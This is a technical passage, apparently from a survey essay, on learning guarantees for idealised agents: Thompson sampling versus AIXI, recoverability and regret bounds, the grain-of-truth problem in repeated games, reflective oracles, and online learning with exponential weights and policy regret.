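Leike and Hutter accept the objection that such a prior is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Solomonoff's prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length. One could require that short programs translate between this language and some reference language, but the result would then depend on the reference language. Also, in their own construction, running the ordinary language on the dogmatic one takes only about 10 bits. Orseau's result doesn't depend on a bad choice of prior, although the failure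 it establishes may be much milder.

There are exceptions. If AIXI maximises only the next reward, the prospect of losing later rewards cannot affect its actions. And in finite-state environments where every policy keeps returning to every state, a Bayes-optimal agent converges to optimal behaviour, provided its planning horizon keeps growing. No punishment in these environments can be permanent. The low-stakes condition therefore helps secure convergence that positive prior weight on the true environment cannot guarantee by itself.

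### Acting on a randomly drawn environment

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, examines eight notions of optimality and finds that only asymptotic optimality is achievable, nontrivial and independent of the prior. It requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best available from its current situation. An agent that uses Thompson sampling can guarantee this, but AIXI can't. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard because its class of environments is so general, and recommends adding exploration like that of Thompson sampling to correct this shortcoming.

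In the version that Leike and colleagues studied, the agent draws an environment ρ from its posterior probabilities, as Kosoy's delegative learner does, and follows the best policy for ρ for one *effective horizon* before it draws again. An effective horizon is the shortest run of rounds that contains all but a small fraction ε of the remaining discounted weight. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it lasts 459 rounds. The algorithm lets ε shrink towards zero, so the agent follows each new policy for longer. It needs these long runs because a good policy may take many rounds to bring any reward.

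Under the dogmatic prior, this agent would draw the threatening environment most of the time. But about one draw in 1,025 would give it an ordinary environment, and eventually the best policy for one of these would lead it to the river road. Similarly, the courier would eventually find out whether the closed road has reopened. The posterior probability that it reopened on morning 30 never falls while he stays on the river road, so each draw has at least a fixed chance of sending him to look.

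Leike and colleagues prove that, for every environment μ in a countable class whose members all have positive weight,

E[V*(t) − V(t)] → 0 as t → ∞.

Here V*(t) is the normalised discounted reward that the best policy for μ could earn from the agent's situation in round t, and V(t) is what the agent will earn on average from there. The expectation is over the histories the agent produces in μ.

This is asymptotic optimality "in mean". The probability of a serious mistake in any given round goes to zero, but the agent may keep making such mistakes forever, less and less often. Leike and colleagues give an example in which it does. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a different agent, Inq, for which the gap goes to zero with probability 1. That result also assumes the true environment is computable, and it requires a bounded horizon.

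### Where the proof needs the truth

The agent must first avoid ruling out the true environment μ. Because μ has a positive prior weight, its posterior probability doesn't go to zero, whatever the agent does. For example, if the prior weight is 0.01, the chance that the posterior ever falls below 0.0001 is at most 1 per cent. If μ were missing from the class, the posterior could swing between false hypotheses forever, as it did for the forecaster with a fair coin.

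The merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then shows that the agent's forecasts converge to the truth for the policy it follows. Leike and colleagues deduce that nearly all the posterior probability ends up on environments that agree with μ about the results of that policy. They prove this on average over the prior and then divide by w(μ), so this step also fails if the true environment has zero prior weight.

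AIXI gets this far as well, but the argument can't continue for AIXI, since the surviving environments may disagree about every action it avoids. A Thompson sampler's policy is a random mixture that includes the best policy for each surviving environment. Suppose the agent has at least a 1 per cent chance of following the best policy for μ, and some environment ρ differs from μ by 0.1 in the probabilities it gives to the results. The two environments then differ by at least 0.001 about the results of the agent's actual policy. As differences of that kind disappear, so must the disagreement about the best policy for μ. (The proof uses the square of the chance, because the agent may draw twice within the period.)

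The same reasoning applies to the best policy for ρ. Once a typical ρ agrees with μ about the value of both policies to within δ, we have

V(μ, π_μ) ≤ V(ρ, π_μ) + δ ≤ V(ρ, π_ρ) + δ ≤ V(μ, π_ρ) + 2δ,

where V(ρ, π_μ) is the value in ρ of the best policy for μ, and so on. The middle step holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. If δ is 0.01, an agent that follows π_ρ in the true environment gives up at most 0.02. The agent need not identify μ. It only has to draw environments whose best policies also work well in μ.

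This proof does not require mistakes to be reversible, so the theorem holds even for the courier's two depots, though it means little once he is at the bad one.

### Where recoverability enters

For a bound on regret, we have to compare the agent with one that knew the environment from the start and may now be in a much better situation. The recoverability condition closes this gap. Formally, it requires that

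sup_π |E[V*(t) under π*] − E[V*(t) under π]| → 0 as t → ∞,

where π* is the best policy for the environment and "sup" picks out the policy π with the largest difference. In the depot example, the best policy leads to a future worth 1 and the worst to a future worth 0, so the difference is always 1.

If an environment in the class is recoverable, the proof makes two comparisons. Asymptotic optimality brings the sampler's expected reward close to the best available from its own situation. Recoverability brings that value close to the best available to an agent that made no mistakes. So from some round t₀ on, the sampler's expected discounted reward falls short of any other policy's by less than ε. Leike and colleagues convert this into a bound on undiscounted regret over m rounds,

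t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H(1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the effective horizon at round m. Dividing by m makes the first term negligible over a long enough run. The last term becomes negligible too if H grows more slowly than m. Since ε can be as small as we like, average regret goes to zero.

Recoverability is a very strong requirement if the discount γ is fixed, but if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, the agent may keep spending a fixed share of its life on exploration. Leike and colleagues suggest giving round t a weight of e^(−√t)/√t. For ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is then about 940 rounds at round 10,000 and about 9,200 at round 1,000,000. With a growing horizon, all finite-state communicating environments are recoverable, even if the agent sees their states only indirectly.

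If t₀ were 20,000, the bound over a million rounds would be about 39,000, or 0.039 per round. But the theorem doesn't specify t₀, which depends on the true environment and its prior weight. Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate is probably impossible for such large classes. An environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the action that matters in that environment isn't optimal under any other hypothesis, the agent may need around 10³⁰¹ draws before trying it.

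### What the exploration costs

Because a Thompson sampler acts on unlikely hypotheses, it can also have high regret when every mistake is reversible. Leike and colleagues give an example with many actions, which can be adapted to the courier. One familiar route delivers 99.9 per cent of parcels on time. Exactly one of a thousand other routes delivers all of them, and the rest deliver none. The courier considers each of the thousand equally likely to be the perfect one. Over 1,000 mornings with γ = 0.99, a Bayes-optimal courier keeps to the familiar route and has a total regret of 1. A Thompson sampler that draws anew each morning tries about 500 bad routes on average before it finds the perfect one, for a regret of about 500.

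Leike and colleagues observe that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because there might be hidden treasure inside. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that this exploration dooms such agents in environments with traps. AIXI may avoid this, since it can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Whether it decides well depends on its prior, and a dogmatic prior can make it avoid harmless actions too.

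### An agent larger than its world

If the true environment isn't computable, AIXI's log-loss bound still holds, but Demski and Garrabrant say nobody knows whether AIXI would act well. They cite two optimality results for actions, AIXI's optimality on average over its own prior and a theorem on Thompson sampling, and both assume realizability.

Demski and Garrabrant are more concerned about the agent's size relative to its environment than about whether physics is computable. Realizability is a mild assumption for AIXI only because AIXI is far larger than any environment it considers, so it can hold an exact model of each one and work out the consequences of every possible plan. An agent that is part of its environment can do neither. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory may use idealised agents that nobody could build, but they doubt that this idealisation captures the problems that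 an agent smaller than its environment has to solve.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI isn't even *limit computable*, which is a weaker requirement than being computable. This means that no program can keep revising its guesses at AIXI's actions and be guaranteed to settle on the right ones. However, the paper constructs a limit-computable agent whose expected reward is within any chosen ε of AIXI's, though there may be no way to tell when the guesses at its actions have settled.

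No deterministic computable policy can become optimal in every computable environment, even on average over time. Lattimore and Hutter show this by describing, for any such policy, an environment that runs a copy of the policy to predict its next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. This environment is computable because the policy is. The policy earns 0 in every round, while an agent that always chose a different action would earn 1. They leave open whether a randomised computable policy could become optimal in every computable environment, but they think it unlikely.

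## Players who must learn about each other

Two competing learners can produce, without anyone designing it, the same difficulty as an environment that runs a copy of a policy in order to thwart it. Each learner is part of the other's environment, so realizability requires each player's hypothesis class to include the other player and the way that player learns. Game theorists call the problem of finding large classes that meet this requirement the *grain of truth problem*. Many natural classes can't meet it, because a player who best-responds to the hypotheses in the class ends up with a strategy outside the class.

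### How accurate forecasts lead to equilibrium

Suppose Ana and Ben play *matching pennies* every day. Each shows one side of a coin. If the sides match, Ana wins £1 from Ben, and if they differ, Ben wins £1 from Ana. Game theorists call a player's policy a *strategy*. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player could gain by changing only their own strategy, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by doing so. If Ana and Ben care only about the current day, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose by flipping a fair coin.

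Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave conditions under which players learn to play an equilibrium. The same game repeats forever, and each player knows their own payoffs and sees what everyone does. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to it. If every player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, then with probability 1 the course of play eventually resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, for any ε above zero. The players needn't know each other's payoffs or assume the others are rational.

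The proof uses the grain of truth to show that forecasts become accurate. If Ana gives Ben's true strategy positive weight, Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem applies, and her forecasts for the rest of the game converge to the truth. A best response to a nearly correct forecast is nearly a best response to the real Ben. The same holds for Ben, so neither has much to gain by changing strategy. If the true strategies have zero weight, this argument has no starting point. (Kalai and Lehrer's own condition is slightly weaker than positive weight and matches that of the merging theorem.)

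Ana may remain wrong about how Ben would respond to a move she never makes, just as the courier may remain wrong about a road he never tries. This is why the theorem concerns the course of play and not the players' strategies.

Some small classes contain a grain of truth. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 3/4 if they cooperate and 1/4 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. One such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A player who expects such an opponent only has to decide when to start defecting, so the best response is also in the class. Two Bayesian players with priors over this class end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

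Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that this no longer holds if the class also includes *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose Ana expects Ben to defect in round 6, so she defects in round 5, but she also thinks he might be playing tit-for-tat. Ben defects in round 6, as he would under either strategy. Ana can find out which strategy he is playing by cooperating once. This lowers her payoff by 1/4 in that round, but if Ben is playing tit-for-tat, it restores cooperation and raises her payoff by 1/2 in every later round. If she is patient enough, her best response is to defect and later try cooperating again, and no strategy in the class does that.

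### Two players who treat each other as coins

In matching pennies, even a class with infinitely many strategies can fail. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) consider players who each believe that the other is flipping a coin of unknown bias. If they consider all biases equally likely at first, both forecast by Laplace's rule. Ana, who wants the pennies to match, shows heads when Ben has shown more heads than tails. Ben, who wants them to differ, shows tails when Ana has shown more heads than tails.

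If both show heads whenever they are indifferent, Ana shows heads 3 times, then tails 7 times, then heads 11 times. Ben shows heads once, then tails 5 times, then heads 9 times. Each player's runs keep growing by four rounds. The frequencies of heads and tails approach their equilibrium value of 1/2, and so do both players' forecasts. But neither player ever randomizes, so the true probability of the next action is always 0 or 1, and nearly every forecast is wrong by about 1/2.

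More patience wouldn't help, because each player believes that nothing anyone does affects the other's coin. Neither sees a reason to do worse in this round to do better in a later one. Ana could add "Ben plays in lengthening runs" to her hypotheses and win almost every round. But if Ben's hypotheses included an opponent who had noticed his runs, he would stop playing in runs, and Ana's new hypothesis would be false too.

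### Nachbar's inconsistent conditions

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a sense he calls *neutrality*, each player's best response is a strategy that the other had ruled out completely. A later version of the result, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), shows that for a large class of games no beliefs satisfy three conditions at once.

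The first condition, *learnability*, requires each player to learn to predict any strategy in a given set. *Consistency* requires the set to contain a best or nearly best response for each player. The third, a diversity condition, requires the set to contain simple variations of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) lists a further condition, *purity*, in its account of the theorem. For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set must also contain a deterministic strategy that takes only actions to which the randomising one gives more than some fixed probability.

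The theorem applies to games in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player can guarantee less by committing to one action than by responding to what the opponent is doing. Matching pennies is such a game, and it shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose Ana's best response is a deterministic strategy s in the set. The diversity condition implies that the set also contains a strategy for Ben that computes s's move each round and shows the opposite side, so s loses every round against it. But learnability implies that Ana comes to predict Ben's moves almost perfectly, so she would win almost every round by best-responding. Therefore s can't be her best response. The purity condition extends this argument to strategies that randomise.

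In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that the learnability condition is stronger than convergence requires. Players only have to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the set. He finds that, under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, in which players do best by matching their actions. The conditions therefore conflict in fewer games, though they still conflict in some.

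### Payoffs that rule out a tie

Foster and Young's own theorem doesn't restrict the players' priors or even require the players to be Bayesian. It starts with a finite two-player zero-sum game in which both players use all their actions with positive probability in every equilibrium. Before play begins, chance adds a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to every payoff. Both players know the distribution, but each learns only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, discount the future and learn only from the actions they observe.

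A player "learns to predict" if the average squared error of their forecasts for the next round goes to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict. Play also does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If Ana is certain to show heads and Ben predicts this, he shows tails. If Ana predicts that, she shows tails instead. So both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only when both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose Ana values a win with two heads at 1.003, a win with two tails at 0.998 and any loss at −1. Then she is indifferent only if the probability she assigns to Ben showing heads is exactly 1.998/4.001, or about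 0.4994.

There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories after ten rounds, so her learning rule can produce at most about a million different forecasts. If payoffs are drawn at random, the probability that any of these forecasts makes her exactly indifferent between her actions is zero. The same holds after any number of rounds, so with probability 1 she never randomises, and neither does Ben. Foster and Young credit this argument to James Jordan and extend it to patient players. They show that accurate prediction would force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires payoffs that have probability zero.

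For almost all randomly drawn payoffs in these games, then, the two players' priors cannot both satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, because both players would then learn to predict each other, which the theorem rules out. A larger hypothesis class can't solve this, because the theorem covers every learning rule.

### An agent that looks up its own next move

A single agent faces the same contradiction when its environment contains a predictor of its behaviour. Suppose a device announces the probability p that the agent will show heads, and the agent then wins £1 if it shows the side given the lower probability. The agent shows tails if p is above 1/2, which makes the true probability of heads 0, and shows heads otherwise, which makes it 1, so no value of p is correct. Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*.

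Realizability would give the agent such a device in the form of a complete model of itself, which is the logical obstacle Matolcsi raised.

Even an agent that doesn't try to contradict its predictor may need too much computation to be in its own hypothesis class. Suppose the class contains every program that takes at most a million steps per round. A Bayesian agent that runs all of them needs far more than a million steps per round, so an environment that contains a copy of the agent isn't in the class. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the agent then needs more steps too. AIXI has the same problem, since it considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself. When two AIXI agents play each other, neither has the true environment among its hypotheses.

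Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on statistical learning, doubts that size alone prevents learning. In an online comment, he accepts that a learner can't simulate a process more complex than itself but asks when learning requires an exact simulation. Suppose someone labels every network of points by one of two rules. The label is either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. No one knows an efficient way to compute either number for large networks. But a learner who can choose a network only needs to ask for the label of one with ten points, all connected to each other. If the label is 10, the first rule is true, and if it is 1, the second is. Pathak suggests that the difficulty of learning comes from the complexity of the whole class of hypotheses, not of each hypothesis in it.

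Pathak's example shows that a learner can identify a rule it can't compute, but the learner still can't predict the label of the next large network. A performance guarantee requires those predictions, or at least good decisions that don't depend on them. Pathak acknowledges that his notion of learning may differ from the one he is questioning. The theorems of Kalai and Lehrer and of Blackwell and Dubins also assume that the player can work out the probability of each observation under every hypothesis. The diagonal argument doesn't depend on limited computing time, since an agent with unlimited time would still find no correct value of p.

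Pathak's doubt counts against the idea that an agent must model everything to act well. An agent with Plaut's mentor can act well without any model of the environment, and a partial hypothesis could describe the useful regularities of an opponent that is too complex to simulate. But both approaches give up the requirement that some hypothesis describe the whole environment. The grain of truth problem is whether a class of hypotheses can meet that requirement.

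### An oracle that may answer at random

The device failed because the agent switched from one certain action to the other at p = 1/2. If the agent flipped a fair coin at that point, p = 1/2 would be correct. Reflective oracles, which Kusum used for a predictor, generalise this approach.

A query to the oracle consists of a randomised program, an input and a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs heads on that input with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The program may query the same oracle, even about itself.

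A program might ask the oracle whether the program itself will output heads with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output heads, and if it always answered no, the program would always output heads, so both answers would be wrong. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs heads with a probability of exactly 1/2, and at that value the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

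Some programs run forever without producing any output. If a program outputs heads with probability 0.3 and tails with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops, the oracle may treat the probability of heads as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. It must then treat the probability of tails as 1 minus that number.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that such oracles exist, but their proof gave no way to construct one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a limit-computable reflective oracle. Their procedure builds longer and longer lists of approximate answers, checks each list by running the programs for a limited time, and backtracks when it finds an inconsistency.

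Their class contains everything that randomised programs with access to one such oracle can compute, including all computable policies. A Bayesian agent with a prior over the class also belongs to it, because the agent can use the oracle to compute the average forecast over all hypotheses. To find each hypothesis's forecast, it asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, until the result is accurate enough.

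The agent also has to choose the better action, and no finite accuracy is enough if two actions are tied. So it writes a program that outputs heads with probability

½(1 + V(heads) − V(tails)),

where V is the expected future reward of each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then it asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, and the agent shows heads. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal. Ana and Ben can thus each hold a prior over the class, best-respond to it, and still play strategies to which the other gave positive weight.

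Wyeth and colleagues explain that the class avoids the impossibility results because it satisfies learnability, consistency and the diversity condition but not purity. It contains a strategy that in round t queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list will do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so each one takes an action in some round that the querying strategy never takes in that round.

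Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because it requires payoffs that could be any real number in an interval, while this class is countable. Their argument about ties also fails, because the way the oracle completes programs that never stop can shift the players' forecasts enough to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

### Which players reach an equilibrium

If the players know the game, Bayesian best responses are enough. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable repeated game, players with suitable priors over the class satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so their play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads or tails at random, about equally often, although their decision rule does not require them to randomise. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein claimed convergence for Bayesian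 players in 2016, but according to Wyeth and colleagues, they did not state the result quite correctly or prove it. The earlier work also assumed that the players know the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough for Bayesian players. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show this for matching pennies with dogmatic priors. Ana might repeat heads, heads, tails forever while Ben always shows heads. She wins two rounds out of three, and he wins one. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but because of their priors, neither ever tries.

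Thompson sampling avoids this, because it is asymptotically optimal for any countable class that includes the true environment. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied that theorem to their class and showed that if all players use Thompson sampling over the class, then in any computable game the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response goes to 1. The game needn't be repeated, and the players needn't know that other players exist. The proof still requires realizability, which holds because the Thompson sampler is itself in the class, provided its prior weights are computable to any accuracy and add up to 1.

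This equilibrium is weaker than one in which players also respond well to moves that nobody makes. Like the single-agent theorem, it doesn't protect players from traps.

All these results assume that every player uses the same reflective oracle, so although the players no longer need to guess each other's strategies, they must agree in advance on how to break every tie. Many reflective oracles exist, and a strategy computable with one may lie outside the class built on another. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

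### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent might also be uncertain about what it will do later. Wyeth and colleagues apply their class to *Self-AIXI*, an earlier proposal for an agent that predicts its own later actions, as it would another player's, instead of planning its whole future. It then chooses the current action with the highest expected reward given those predictions. The original argument that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's behaviour assumed that the agent's policy belonged to its own class of possible policies, but gave no example of such a class. Reflective oracles provide one. The argument also needs a technical condition that no one has shown to hold for any pair of policy and environment classes.

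*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the agent hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, so it can treat its own actions as evidence about other agents. For example, an agent that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can infer that the copy will probably cooperate too.

Suppose the agent faces the payoffs above and thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability q. Its expected reward is 3q/4 if it cooperates and 1 − 3q/4 if it defects, so it cooperates when q is above 2/3. An agent that treats the other's move as independent of its own always defects, because defecting gives 1/4 more reward whatever the other player does. The agents in this theory follow *evidential decision theory*, which means choosing the action that would be the best news about the world, even if the action doesn't cause the good outcome.

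These agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with the others'. This doesn't have to be a Nash equilibrium, since copies can cooperate. The convergence proof assumes a grain of truth, which here means that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe with the agent in it. The work again uses reflective oracles to satisfy this assumption, with a hypothesis class that contains every computable universe and a prior that favours simple ones.

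## Online learning with no assumption about the environment

Reflective oracles achieve realizability by enlarging the hypothesis class until it contains the other players and the agent itself. Online learning theory provides the strongest counterexample to the claim that performance guarantees need realizability, because its guarantees require no hypotheses about the environment. The learner has a fixed list of *experts*, which may be actions, policies or human advisers, and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them. A simple algorithm achieves this for every sequence of losses, even one that an adversary designs to defeat it.

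### Exponential weights

Suppose the courier can choose among 100 routes, and each evening's traffic reports tell him what he would have lost on each. He gives each route a weight of e^(−ηL), where L is the total loss he would have had so far on that route and η is a small positive number. Each morning he picks a route at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If η is 0.06, an extra loss of 1 on a route lowers its weight by about 6 per cent, so he takes routes that keep doing worse than the others less and less often.

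The lecture notes *Online Learning* bound his regret by following the sum of the weights. With N experts, the sum starts at N. After T rounds it is at least e^(−ηL*), the weight of the best expert, whose total loss is L*. A lemma of Hoeffding's shows that a round in which the learner's expected loss is ℓ changes the logarithm of the sum by at most −ηℓ + η²/8. High losses would therefore shrink the sum quickly, but it can't fall below the best expert's weight. If L is now the learner's total expected loss, adding up the rounds gives

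−ηL* ≤ ln N − ηL + η²T/8,

and so

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η to √(8 ln N/T) makes the two terms on the right equal, and the bound becomes

L − L* ≤ √(T ln N/2).

For 100 routes and 10,000 mornings this is about 152, or 0.015 per morning. The proof uses only the fact that each loss lies between 0 and 1. It needs no true hypothesis and no fixed averages. (The Bayesian forecaster's log-loss bound comes from a similar calculation.)

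Exponential weights can handle the change that made explore-then-commit perform badly. When the two roads swapped their average losses on morning 601, the courier who had committed to the river road lost about 1,820 more than he would have by always taking the hill road. If he uses exponential weights with traffic reports instead, his expected regret against either road is at most about 59. The best policy for that environment switches roads on morning 601 and loses 120 less than always taking the hill road, so his expected regret against that policy is at most about 179.

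No algorithm can do much better in general. Suppose a separate fair coin flip decides whether each of the 100 routes has a loss of 0 or 1 each morning. However the courier chooses, his expected loss over 10,000 mornings is 5,000, but the route with the lowest total typically loses only about 4,875, so his expected regret is about 125.

The best value of η depends on the length of the run, which the learner may not know. For that case, *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) lets η shrink over time and proves a bound of √(T ln N). In the example this bound is about 215, compared with 304 from the textbook theorem it improves on.

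The size of the losses matters more. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses with any fixed maximum, and the best bound grows in proportion to that maximum. If the courier could lose 10,000 in a single morning, the bound would be about 1.5 million. So the guarantee still needs the part of the low-stakes condition that limits losses.

Often the courier sees only the loss on the route he took. He can then use EXP3, a version of the algorithm that estimates the missing losses. It divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that route and counts the other routes' losses as zero, which makes every estimate correct on average. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a regret bound of √(7Tk ln k) for k actions. Over 10,000 mornings this is about 312 for two routes and 5,700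 for 100. Adding routes raises the bound much more than it would if the courier saw every loss, because he has to try each route to learn about it.

### Losses that depend on earlier actions

The guarantee for exponential weights compares the courier's losses with the losses of a fixed route, calculated from the traffic reports. If his van doesn't affect the traffic, these are the losses he would have had by taking that route every day. In a reactive environment, a different choice yesterday might have changed today's losses, so the calculated losses may differ from the ones he would have had.

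In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs multiplied by four, Ana and Ben each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Ben plays tit-for-tat, and Ana always defects. She gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 1,003 points over 1,000 rounds.

Given the moves Ben actually made, defecting was the better choice in every round, so Ana has no regret by this measure. But if she had always cooperated, Ben would have cooperated too, and she would have earned 3,000 points.

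Exponential weights also leads Ana to defect. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating against either of Ben's moves, so the weight on cooperating keeps shrinking. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and η set for a run of 10,000 rounds, the probability that she cooperates is below 0.003 after 1,000 rounds. Always cooperating would give her a regret of 1 point per round by this measure, even though she would earn almost three times as much.

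Learning theorists call this measure *external regret*. Let fₜ be the loss in round t, which may depend on all the player's actions X₁, …, Xₜ so far. External regret against a fixed action y is the expected value of

Σ [fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)].

The second term is the loss from playing y in round t after the same earlier actions. Arora and colleagues object that these comparisons together describe an impossible situation, in which the adversary responds to the player's real actions while the player secretly plays y in every round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation of external regret when the adversary adapts to the player.

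A player can reduce her external regret by making the alternatives worse. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose one action causes every action to have a loss of 1 in the next round. A player who keeps choosing that action loses 1 in almost every round, but her external regret stays below a constant because no other action would have done better in those rounds.

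### Policy regret and limited memory

Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret* instead, which compares the player with what would have happened if she had followed the comparator from the start:

E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

Policy regret equals external regret in an oblivious environment. Always defecting against tit-for-tat has a policy regret of nearly 2 points per round, while always cooperating has none.

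No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret in every environment. The proof uses essentially the same choice as the example of the courier's two depots. The player's algorithm chooses some first action with positive probability p, and if there are two actions, the adversary can pick one for which p is at least 1/2. The adversary sets every later loss to 1 if the player starts with that action and to 0 if she doesn't. Her expected loss is then about pT, while always playing a different action would have incurred no loss. Her external regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss from the second round on.

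An adversary can also exploit a particular algorithm without making everything depend on the first action. Suppose the adversary runs a copy of EXP3 on the player's history and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to choose that action. If the player uses EXP3, its probabilities approach a uniform distribution, so with two actions it loses about 1/2 per round. If the player instead always took the same action, the copy's probability of choosing that action would approach zero, and so would the player's average loss.

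A limit on the adversary's memory makes low policy regret possible. An adversary has memory m if its losses depend only on the player's current action and previous m actions. For tit-for-tat, m is 1. Arora and colleagues divide the run into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m. An ordinary bandit algorithm picks one action for each block and then receives the block's average loss as if it were the loss from a single round.

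After the first m rounds of a block, the losses are the same as if the player had always taken that action. The earlier blocks therefore distort the comparison by at most m per block. If the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the new policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For EXP3, the best block length gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2), and the player doesn't need to know m. Over a million rounds against tit-for-tat, Ana would use blocks of 47 rounds, and the bound is about 43,000 with losses scaled to be at most 1 per round. She earns at least about 2.8 points per round on average, compared with 1 if she always defects.

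The adversary's limited memory acts as a low-stakes condition because the effects of any action wear off after m rounds. Arora and colleagues compare this condition to earlier work by Ryabko and Hutter, who proved that agents can learn in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. Neither exponential weights nor the block method needs a hypothesis that describes the adversary.

### Treating whole policies as actions

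A single action repeated forever is a weak comparator in many environments. In *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment?* (2003), de Farias and Megiddo consider a list of strategies, called experts, that may respond to what the agent sees. Their follow-up, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004), gives a general method that does as well in the long run as the best expert. The agent follows one expert for a long block of rounds, records the expert's average result and uses these averages to choose the next expert, as if each expert were one action in a bandit problem.

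Long blocks work if the situation at the start of a block soon stops mattering. Suppose that for every policy on the list, the starting situation changes the total loss in a block by at most 50. In a block of 5,000 rounds, it then changes the average loss per round by at most 0.01. Testing 20 policies for one block each takes 100,000 rounds, which is 1 per cent of a run of ten million. Leaving random variation aside, if each policy's long-run average loss stays fixed, the agent can then keep to the policy with the lowest average and lose little.

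Tit-for-tat shows why a short memory isn't enough when the experts are policies. Suppose Ana tests tit-for-tat against Ben, who also plays it, just after a block in which she defected. She starts by cooperating while Ben copies her last defection. In the next round she copies his defection and he copies her cooperation, and they keep alternating. Because of how the block started, she averages 2 points per round however long it lasts, while two tit-for-tat players who both start by cooperating get 3.

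According to Arora and colleagues, the analysis in *Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (2006) assumes that a player can estimate the true value of a constant action by repeating it for long enough, starting at any point in the game. This assumption rules out traps, but it doesn't require the player to have a model of the environment. (Bounded inductive agents also learn by testing, but they test hypotheses about the rewards of their actions.)

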